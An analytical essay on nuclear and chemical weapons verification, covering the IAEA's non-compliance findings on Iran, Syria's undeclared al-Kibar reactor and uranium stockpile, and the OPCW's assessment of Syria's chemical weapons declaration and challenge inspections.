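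Overstating waste can hide a removal of material, as with the invented discard that Buechler described. But Iran had kept the waste, so inspectors could still check the figure nearly twenty years later. In February 2024 Iran corrected its reports, which closed the gap at Isfahan but left one at the laboratory. The agency said measurement error could not explain the remaining gap. Iran then said the agency's calculation was wrong and demanded that the Isfahan reports be changed again.

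Iran points out that the material had been under the agency's seals since 2003. The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after that, but not that Iran's original figure was right. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency believes the uranium used at Lavisan-Shian was drawn from about 10 kg of undeclared metal from the laboratory. This much natural uranium contains only about 70 grams of uranium-235, so it is useless as the core of a bomb. According to the agency, however, Iran used it to develop a neutron source that would start a bomb's chain reaction.

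An independent regulator with the right to weigh the laboratory's waste in the 1990s might have caught this discrepancy without knowing anything about Lavisan-Shian, because the laboratory was a known AEOI facility.

### The non-compliance finding of June 2025

In a report of 31 May 2025 covering the four cases, the agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the uranium, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside safeguards, as Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports.

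The agency also found no credible indication that such a program still existed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses both findings, and Iran's reply quotes the second at length. Iran also argues that the Board closed the whole question in December 2015, after the nuclear deal, but that was more than two years before the archive came to light and before anyone had sampled Turquzabad or Varamin.

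On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several places. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board complained that Iran had cleaned up sites, given explanations that were not technically credible and not said where the material or equipment was now. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted.

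The Board found that Iran had failed for six years to answer questions about its declaration. The complaint was well founded, though it mostly concerned work that had ended two decades earlier. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb or had diverted declared uranium. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and that this leads people to misrepresent findings of it.

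The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board delayed doing so. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says members wanted to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had opposed the resolution and have vetoes.

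### Enriched uranium without continuity of knowledge

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, the day after the non-compliance finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. Until then, it had known a great deal about Iran's declared uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock on 13 June at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent material. The agency estimated the rest using information from Iran and how the plants had operated before.

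At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the standard formula, enriching it from 60 percent to weapon-grade, or 90 percent, takes about 1 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent from natural uranium.

The figure is still the best available, but it applies only to a single day. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to Murphy. It cannot say how much survived the bombing, where the rest is or whether Iran has enriched any of it further. By November 2026 the agency had not checked the material for 17 months, though it aims to check such material every month.

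Inspectors may find it difficult to restore continuity of knowledge even if Iran lets them back in. If Iran then presented 90 percent of the 60 percent material in good order and said that the bombing had destroyed the rest, the missing tenth would be 44 kg, which contains slightly more than one significant quantity of uranium-235. Inspectors would have to decide whether that uranium was in the rubble, and might not be able to measure it accurately enough to tell. Because of the attacks, Iran can now explain a shortfall in a way that may well be true but is hard to check.

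The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges. In February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, it lost access to the workshops that make and test them, so it cannot say how many Iran has. So little enrichment work remains that a fairly small undeclared plant could finish it.

Iran had already made inspections harder in September 2023, when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Iran's agreement with the agency allows it to reject individual inspectors, and Iran notes that about 125 were still assigned to it at the end of 2024. The agency said the loss of expertise seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants.

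After the 2025 attacks, Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but in September it signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo on how inspections of all its declared plants and material would resume. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution on Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, beginning a war that was still going on in November 2026.

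Since then inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and again in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's conclusion of 13 November that it could not say whether Iran had diverted declared material. This does not mean that Iran has done so, because the agency would have to reach the same conclusion about an honest government that kept inspectors out.

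### The Isfahan plant, declared and never inspected

On 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning, and no inspector has seen the plant.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats thought it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images before the second round of attacks, but the images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

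In February 2026 the agency asked to examine the plant's design. It offered to do this at the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran, so Iran would not have had to take anyone to the site first. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not arrange the meeting. The agency could not verify that the plant had been attacked, because it did not know which building to look for in the satellite images.

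The declaration was still useful because it told the agency that the plant existed and gave inspectors a specific question that Iran has to keep refusing to answer. Without it, they might not have known to ask. But the agency cannot use the declaration to establish whether the plant is a finished enrichment hall, an empty tunnel or a ruin.

### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran says that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. In February 2026 it told the agency that such inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with Iran's essential security. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it added that the United States sits on the Board of Governors and would learn what inspectors found, with no guarantee that it would not use the findings to choose targets. Iran also cited an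 American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

This argument is stronger than the one North Korea made in 1993, when it refused to open military sites for fear that more demands would follow. Iran had put its main enrichment plants under safeguards, and two of the agency's member states bombed them, although the agency has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The danger was still present in the week of the September vote. The Associated Press (2026) reported that American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. If Iran still has its enriched uranium, accurately reporting where it is could help an enemy destroy it.

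The agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented but says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany also cite the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed plants. In November Grossi proposed that inspectors return in small steps.

Iran's security argument can explain its refusals over the uranium stock and the Isfahan plant. It is a weaker explanation for those over the ten other declared facilities outside Bushehr that the 2025 attacks left undamaged, such as the research reactor in Tehran, whose location is well known. It cannot explain the loss of access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021 or the unanswered questions about Turquzabad, because both came before the bombing. A government that had secretly moved its uranium to a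 new enrichment plant would make the same argument, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether Iran has done so.

On 7 December 2026 Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the supreme leader had not authorized talks, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations. If Iran builds replacements at new sites and keeps to its reading of the reporting rule, it will not tell the IAEA about them until about six months before uranium arrives.

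## Syria's al-Kibar reactor: a state that declared nothing

Until 2026 the main facility in Syria's nuclear accounts was a research reactor near Damascus that Syria bought from China in 1991 for training and making radioisotopes. Its output is 30 kilowatts, as Crail reported in *IAEA Disputes Syrian Uranium Claims*. According to The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, its small load of highly enriched uranium can last up to a decade, so an inspector would have seen little change in the stock from year to year.

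From 2001 Syria was also building a much larger reactor at al-Kibar (Dair Alzour in IAEA documents), beside the Euphrates in the eastern desert. It was designed for about 25 megawatts of heat, more than 800 times the output of the Damascus reactor, and would have burned natural uranium metal instead of enriched fuel from China. No material needed to move between the two reactors, so the accounts in Damascus would have balanced whether or not al-Kibar existed. Al-Kibar also held no fuel before 2007, so there was nothing there for material accounting to count.

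Inspectors did find small-scale undeclared work in Damascus. Routine wipe samples from 2008 and 2009 contained uranium particles that matched nothing in Syria's inventory. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container. In November 2009 it admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011), one of a series of reports with that title, the agency found this account consistent with its own results. Sampling at a declared building could therefore expose a breach this small, but inspectors later learned that Syria had also been hiding 73 tonnes of uranium elsewhere.

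### Construction, bombing and burial

Syria started construction between April and August 2001, judging by satellite images described in the agency's first report of the series (2008). American intelligence took six years to work out what the building was. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the officials said they had learned in 2001 of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, which had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, and in 2005 they had indications of a project somewhere in the al-Kibar region. They searched images of the area and found a large, plain building.

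The analysts still could not tell what the building was for. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid a profile much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and had put the cooling water tank underground. The analysts also saw no heavy power supply or ventilation.

In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken in and around the building during construction, and matched the doors, windows and holes in the walls to those in the satellite images. The photographs showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and, on top of it, a pattern of vertical tubes like the one at Yongbyon. The officials would not say who had taken the photographs.

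Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, about a month after Syria had finished the pump house. Syrian crews covered the wreck with tarpaulins, took out equipment, blew up what was left on 10 October and buried it by the end of the month. Then they put up a metal-framed building on the site. The demolition briefly helped the analysts, because it stripped away the light walls and exposed the reinforced concrete around the reactor.

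The United States did not tell the IAEA about this until April 2008, a year after it had obtained the photographs and seven months after the bombing. An American official explained that Syria might have felt pressure to retaliate against Israel if the story had come out sooner. This was a serious reason for silence after the strike, but it does not explain the silence from spring to September 2007. The agency protested that the late information and the use of force had "severely hampered" its work. In the summer of 2007, an inspector could have settled the question by entering the building. Syria might well have refused entry, but it would have had to explain its refusal while the building could still be inspected.

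### One visit and Syria's explanations

On 2 May 2008 the agency asked to visit al-Kibar and three other sites that some governments had linked to it. Syria agreed only to the al-Kibar visit. Satellite images showed that shortly after the request, crews landscaped the other three sites and removed large containers. The agency acknowledged that this work might have been unrelated to the reactor.

Inspectors visited al-Kibar on 23 June 2008. They could enter every remaining building and take samples, but they received no documents about the destroyed building, which Syria said was a military building for missiles. Over the next three years, the agency compared Syria's explanations with the evidence, but Syria did not allow a second visit.

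| Evidence | Syria's explanation | The IAEA's assessment by May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The wreck had a large central hall, a cylindrical shield and a probable pond for spent fuel | The building was for missiles | Its layout and openings were unsuitable for assembling, storing or launching missiles |
| Pumps and pipes could carry river water to the building and back to the river | The pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away | Syria connected them to that plant only after the bombing, when it also removed parts of the return pipe |
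| The site had buried high-voltage equipment | The local electricity supply was too weak and unreliable for a reactor | The supply was possibly sufficient, and inspectors saw all the river pumps running |
| Syria's atomic energy body bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete a better radiation shield | It was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | The shipping papers gave the use as acid filtration, and the buyer stopped deliveries after the bombing |
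| Samples contained particles of processed natural uranium | They came from Israeli missiles | This had a low probability |

The water system is probably the strongest of this evidence. Inspectors saw the pumps and calculated that they could cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and dated satellite images contradict Syria's account of what the pumps were for. The samples also contained graphite, which such a reactor uses to slow neutrons, and stainless steel. These findings are much weaker, because the graphite particles were too small to test for purity and the steel has many other uses.

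The dispute over the uranium lasted longest. Syria pointed out that one sample contained three particles, while four others taken within 30 meters contained none. It argued that the particles must have come from Israel's missiles, whose composition only Israel knew. The agency asked Israel, which replied that it could not have been the source. Its answer was of little value, since Israel was a party to the dispute and gave no details.

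The particles themselves were better evidence. Uranium munitions normally use depleted rather than natural uranium. In its February 2009 report, the agency found that the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with munitions. Syria's point about the uneven samples does not help its case much either, because a uranium missile that exploded in the building would probably have scattered particles widely.

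The agency could not say where the particles came from. They were hard to explain because its informants had told it that the reactor had never held fuel. People or equipment could have carried them from a fuel plant, but as of 2009 nobody had shown the agency such a plant.

Syria's accounts were useful in one respect, because they gave the IAEA a reason, independent of American photographs, to keep asking questions. The particles were of a type missing from Syria's declared inventory, and the IAEA (2009) told Syria that this raised questions about whether its declaration was correct and complete.

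### The finding of 2011

In November 2008 the agency could not rule out that the building had a non-nuclear use. By May 2011 it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors had not returned to the site in the meantime, but the agency had analyzed the particles further, bought a radar image of the wreck and studied the photographs, which it called "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the reactor's size.

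Syria caused most of the delay by putting off the agency's repeated requests. In July 2008 it postponed a second visit until it had made "the necessary arrangements". In August it said further steps had to wait for the sample results. Once it had the results, it said the sites were military and it owed no more information. The agency answered, as it had in North Korea's case, that safeguards agreements contain no exemption for military sites, and it offered ways to protect secrets. From August 2009 Syria no longer answered most of the agency's questions.

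Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as director general, wrote to Syria's foreign minister in November 2010, and the minister promised the following February to keep working with the agency. Syria then let inspectors visit a plant at Homs, where it had made the yellowcake for the work in Damascus, but gave them nothing on al-Kibar. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Amano said that Syria had had "ample time" and that the agency had enough information to draw a conclusion.

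The agency also had to decide how much proof was enough. In its May 2011 report, it said that absolute proof of whether a state is complying is impossible, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knows. This seems the right standard, because if the agency had to examine a reactor before reaching any conclusion, a government could avoid a finding by burying the reactor, as Syria tried to do.

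Two days after the report, Syria pledged to cooperate. The Board of Governors still adopted a resolution on 9 June 2011 that found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it or supplying its design, and reported the case to the Security Council. Syria could not easily have used Iran's argument that no report was due yet. American officials thought the reactor could have started within weeks or months of August 2007, so Syria would probably have been late even under the old 180-day rule.

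### Why no special inspection

A special inspection would have turned the agency's requests into a legal demand. The agency had used this power only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited it to check secret plutonium experiments from the Ceaușescu years, and the director general reported the results within four months, according to the Belfer Center. In 1993 the agency sought a special inspection in North Korea, which refused.

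*The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) argued that the agency should stop relying on voluntary cooperation. If Syria refused a binding request for a special inspection, the Board could find it in non-compliance for refusing, without having to prove what the building had been. *If Not Now, When?* (Albright and Brannan, 2010) made the case again and quoted the American envoy to the IAEA, Glyn Davies, as saying that it had been "years since the IAEA had its one crack at this".

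The Board could have asked for a special inspection, but the decision belonged to the director general, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe* explains. Neither ElBaradei nor Amano requested one. The North Korean precedent was probably a large part of the reason, since the request to inspect there had set off an international crisis and the inspectors never got in. The agency also had less to gain at al-Kibar, where Syria had already removed or buried most of the evidence. If Syria had prepared the other three sites well and then let inspectors in, it could have presented a clean result as proof of innocence. The Board eventually found, without a special inspection, that Syria had built an undeclared reactor. This was a stronger finding than a refusal would have supported, since a refusal would have proved only that Syria had kept inspectors out.

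The comparison with North Korea, however, overstates the danger. North Korea had a working reactor and could respond to the agency by making more plutonium, while Syria's reactor was already in ruins. Waiting also lost more than two years after Acton and colleagues' proposal, and it showed other governments that they could refuse access for a long time before anyone invoked the agency's strongest power.

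Later samples strengthen the case for an inspection. In 2024 the Assad government let inspectors sample the three related locations, and they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Syria might have refused an inspection in 2009, but if it had allowed one, inspectors would probably have found the particles then too, since they were still there sixteen years after the agency first asked for access. The agency would then have had a second contaminated site. Israel had not bombed this one in 2007, so Syria could not have blamed the uranium there on the same missiles.

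### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In June 2025, the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access, and inspectors took more samples at the contaminated location. The agency reported the 2024 results to its members in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reports that the new authorities said they had no information that could explain the uranium.

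On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about a different location, which neither government had declared before. In a joint statement that Nuclear Engineering International quotes, Syria's foreign minister said the country had "acted on its own initiative". Israeli and American officials gave Axios a different account in *Scoop* (2026). They said Israel had watched the site, which they called "Site 99", for about two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. When American officials raised the matter, the Syrians said they had not known nuclear material was there. Israel later detected movement at the site and suspected that Syria was trying to take the material, so Washington asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

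The officials had an interest in claiming credit, and they got some details wrong. They called the material yellowcake and expected it to leave the country, but inspectors found uranium metal, which Syria is keeping. Still, the outline of their story is believable and fits what the new authorities said in 2025 about the particles. If it is right, Syria's new government could not have declared the uranium earlier, however honest it was, because the previous government left no account of the material.

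Inspectors reached the material in August 2026. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, with 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). As solid metal, the 73 tonnes would fill less than 4 cubic meters.

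The fuel makes the case that al-Kibar was a reactor much stronger. Yongbyon's core holds about 50 tonnes, and the agency estimated in 2011 that al-Kibar had slightly more fuel channels, so 55 tonnes is about one full load with a little left over.

Excavators at al-Kibar uncovered cooling pipes and other works that the agency judged consistent with a reactor (Zappei, *Site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). The agency now states without qualification that the Assad government was building a reactor and made the fuel for it at a plant in Syria. It also linked one of the three related locations to planned reprocessing (Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). In 2008 American officials had only low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, because they had found neither a reprocessing plant nor work on a bomb.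 The link to planned reprocessing supplies part of that missing evidence, though nobody has reported evidence of bomb design.

Syria has since given the agency accounting reports for the uranium and design information for the reactor, the fuel plant and the store. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to end the non-compliance case but asked for the excavation and reporting to continue, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*.

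Some large questions were still open when it did. Inspectors had found nothing at two other locations they visited in August, but were waiting for sample results. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's role, and that Albright's institute complained that the full scope of the project was still unknown. The source of the uranium is also unclear. In 2004 inspectors saw hundreds of kilograms of yellowcake at Homs, about 1 percent or less of what 73 tonnes of uranium metal would require.

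North Korea had declared a single plutonium campaign, and inspectors needed only a few swipe samples to contradict it. Syria had given no figure or date for al-Kibar that they could test. They could test its story about the pumps and the missiles, but only as far as Syria let them in, and Syria told that story only because foreign governments had found the building. Inspectors now have a figure of 73 tonnes and can check every rod against it. If the Assad government hid a second store that its successors do not know about, inspectors will not find it by checking against that figure.

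## Syria's chemical weapons declaration after 2013

The Syrian government, which had hidden the al-Kibar reactor, also had a large chemical arsenal, and in 2013 it declared most of what outsiders knew about. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans such weapons and requires every member to declare and destroy any it has. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks the declarations and verifies the destruction.

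Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for sarin and other nerve agents, and roughly 1,230 unfilled munitions. Ships carried the chemicals out of the country in 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all of these chemicals and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared have been destroyed.

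This was substantial disarmament, and it would have been worth doing even if the OPCW had known the declaration was incomplete. But inspectors had confirmed only that Syria destroyed what it had declared. According to Al-Bab (2025), people on social media took the OPCW's certification to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

### Amendments, open issues and samples

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with the declaration. When it found a discrepancy, it opened an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria to explain.

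Syria often responded by amending its declaration. In 2014, it added a laboratory for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. By October 2024 it had submitted 20 amendments, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitor. The team had by then resolved seven of the 26 issues it had opened. According to the OPCW, the other 19 concern large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that nobody has verified.

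A long list of amendments does not prove bad faith, since an honest government might also find things it had forgotten. But new information in Syria tended to raise new questions, whereas more records had narrowed the gap in South Africa's uranium accounts. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, complained in 2016 that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab.

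Some of the team's best evidence came from samples. In September 2020 it sampled large storage containers at a declared site and found an undiluted chemical warfare agent, which Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, reported to the Security Council the following June. An undiluted agent in a large container is much harder to explain as residue from declared work than traces on a wall would be. Later samples from two declared sites also contained unexpected chemicals. Syria sent the OPCW explanations for these in late 2023, according to a United Nations summary of a Security Council briefing, but the questions about them led to two more outstanding issues in 2024.

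The team worked slowly because it needed Syria's permission to enter the country. It held its 25th round of consultations in the autumn of 2023, more than two and a half years after the 24th, largely because Syria had refused a visa to one of its experts.

### Sarin attacks after 2014

The strongest evidence against the declaration was that Syrian forces went on using sarin. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin on 24 and 30 March 2017 and with chlorine on 25 March. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW had already held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. OPCW investigators also attributed chlorine attacks in Saraqib and Douma in 2018 to the government.

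The chlorine attacks broke the convention, but they are little evidence of whether the 2013 declaration was complete. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to treat water, so a state need not declare it as a weapon unless it means to use it as one. Sarin has no such civilian use. If Syria had sarin in 2017, it had either kept some of its stock or ingredients out of the declaration or made more afterwards.

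Chemists found evidence for the first possibility. The sarin from Khan Shaykhun contained impurities that matched one of the ingredients Syria had handed over in 2014, and the joint investigation concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with material from Syria's original stockpile. By declaring and surrendering that ingredient, Syria had given investigators a sample they could use to check the rest of its declaration. The investigators also concluded that the bomb had come from an aircraft. Rebels had no aircraft, so theft of the ingredient before 2013, though possible in principle, would not explain the attack.

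In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the organization (OPCW, 2025). According to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), no member had received such a penalty before.

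### Syria's denials and Russia's objections

The Assad government maintained that it had given up its entire arsenal and had never used chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad told the news agency AFP in April 2017 that the Khan Shaykhun attack was a "fabrication". Russia, Assad's main ally, defended this position in the Security Council and vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017.

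Russia still disputes much of the case. According to the United Nations' meeting transcript, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW had politicized the Syrian file for more than ten years and prolonged it to put pressure on Damascus. Russia also doubted that the weapons discovered that year had belonged to the former government, arguing that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of the country and that Islamic State had used chemical agents, including at Marea in September 2015.

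Islamic State did use chemical weapons, but the agent at Marea was sulfur mustard, which is easier to make than sarin. Russia's point about who controlled the sites is more serious. The OPCW recovered most of its physical evidence well over a year after Assad fell, long enough for items to be moved. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The new government also has a political interest in exposing its predecessor.

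These doubts could affect who is blamed for a particular bomb, but they do little to make the declaration more credible. The Assad government itself amended the declaration 20 times, and most of the outstanding issues arose while it was in power and could have answered them.

### What inspectors have found since Assad's fall

The new authorities let the OPCW start visiting sites in March 2025, three months after Assad's fall. The OPCW now had information that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 Syria had declared, might have been involved in chemical weapons work. These locations are leads rather than confirmed weapons sites, and inspectors have visited only a minority of them.

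| Status | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Locations the Assad government declared | 26 | From 2013 |
| Additional locations the OPCW suspects | More than 100 | May 2026 |
| Locations visited since March 2025, some of them already declared | More than 20 | May 2026 |
| Visited locations that Syria may have to declare | At least 4 | May 2026 |
| Production facilities that the new government has added to the declaration | 1 | June 2026 |
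| Storage facilities it has added, which hold the recovered material | 2 | June 2026 |

The two storage facilities should not count as Assad-era sites that inspectors uncovered, because Syria declared them as places where it was keeping the new finds. The production site in the table is therefore the only formerly hidden one that Syria has formally declared since Assad's fall. But in May 2026, inspectors also found undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment at several undeclared locations in central Syria and the north of the coastal region. These locations are confirmed in the sense that inspectors saw the weapons there, even where the OPCW has not yet decided what Syria must declare about the sites themselves.

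Any estimate of the total number of declarable locations will be unreliable until inspectors have visited more of the lower-priority locations. Four of the first 20 or so suspected locations visited appeared to be declarable, and the same rate across the whole list would give about 20. But the OPCW has been visiting what it considers high-priority locations, which should be more likely to be declarable than the rest. It had also not finished analyzing its samples and documents, so the four could become more.

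The May discovery was the most important. Syrian teams working with the OPCW located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin, according to the radio station Hit 96.7. The number of rockets and bombs found equals about 6 percent of the unfilled munitions that Syria first declared. The American representative told the Security Council that the bombs were M4000s, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets resembled those fired at Ghouta. The undeclared bombs are good evidence for investigators' earlier inference, based on fragments, that the government still had M4000 bombs in 2017.

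The munitions were empty, though. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that they belonged to category three, which covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. Syria also declared a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. None of this yet accounts for the large quantities of agent in the 19 outstanding issues, all of which were still open in September.

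Smaller finds suggest that some of the agent may be in poor condition or scattered. In August 2025 inspectors sampled deteriorated, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples from the barrels in January 2026 showed a second agent. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believes to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

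The new government has also provided evidence the OPCW could not get by inspecting buildings. By June, according to Syria's UN ambassador, it had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and assisted 32 visits (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Inspectors have interviewed former chemical weapons experts, and the Syrian authorities arrested 18 suspects in 2026, including senior military and technical officials. These people and documents were in Syria throughout the years when the assessment team was asking its questions.

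Even so, Syria may never complete the declaration. Mohamad Katoub, its ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe it could ever be "100-percent accurate". Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fell, to keep the weapons from extremists, and the strikes may also have destroyed evidence. The war with Iran forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria in March 2026 and suspend their visits until the spring.

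In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. The original decision required Syria to complete all three measures set in 2020 first, and as of late May it had completed none. But in November 2025 the members had authorized the council to consider progress instead. The change was sensible because the old condition required a new government to finish an account of a program it had not run. Under the new condition, restoring Syria's rights was a judgment about its cooperation, not about whether its declaration is complete.

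### The unused right of challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, to resolve a question about compliance. Some researchers now propose a similar right for data centers.

Challenge inspections give the accused state much less control than the IAEA's special inspections do. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see, for example by covering equipment or limiting them to rooms chosen at random. It has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site's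 perimeter. Iraq emptied a military camp of calutron parts in three days in 1991, so 108 hours could be long enough to remove bombs. Inspectors therefore monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait, and they can take samples once inside.

No state is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW has carried out such inspections only as exercises.

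Optimists attribute the absence of challenge inspections to deterrence. If any member can send inspectors anywhere at short notice, cheating is risky, so there may have been few violations to challenge. The right to request inspections may well have discouraged some governments, but it clearly did not discourage Syria. The absence of inspections is also consistent with members being afraid to request them.

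Another explanation is that demanding an inspection is risky for the government that does it. It accuses another government publicly, invites a demand to inspect its own sites in return, and may have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site. The inspection might also find nothing and seem to clear a guilty state, as a special inspection of Syria's nuclear sites might have done. Governments can avoid most of these risks by asking for clarification privately, which the convention also allows.

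Syria shows that the fear of a clean inspection result is realistic. In 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered regular inspections of Barzah, a military research center in Damascus. Inspectors visited twice in 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. The United States, Britain and France still bombed the center in April 2018, saying it was part of Syria's chemical weapons program. When inspectors returned that November, a sample contained a chemical that the convention controls, and Syria could not explain it to the OPCW's satisfaction.

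A third explanation is that members that had suspicions about Syria had less need to use Article IX. The council's decision of September 2013 required Syria to give inspectors access to any site. It also told the OPCW to inspect places that other members identified as part of the program, unless the director-general thought this unwarranted. This explains the lack of a formal challenge to Syria after 2013 better than deterrence does, but it does not apply to other members.

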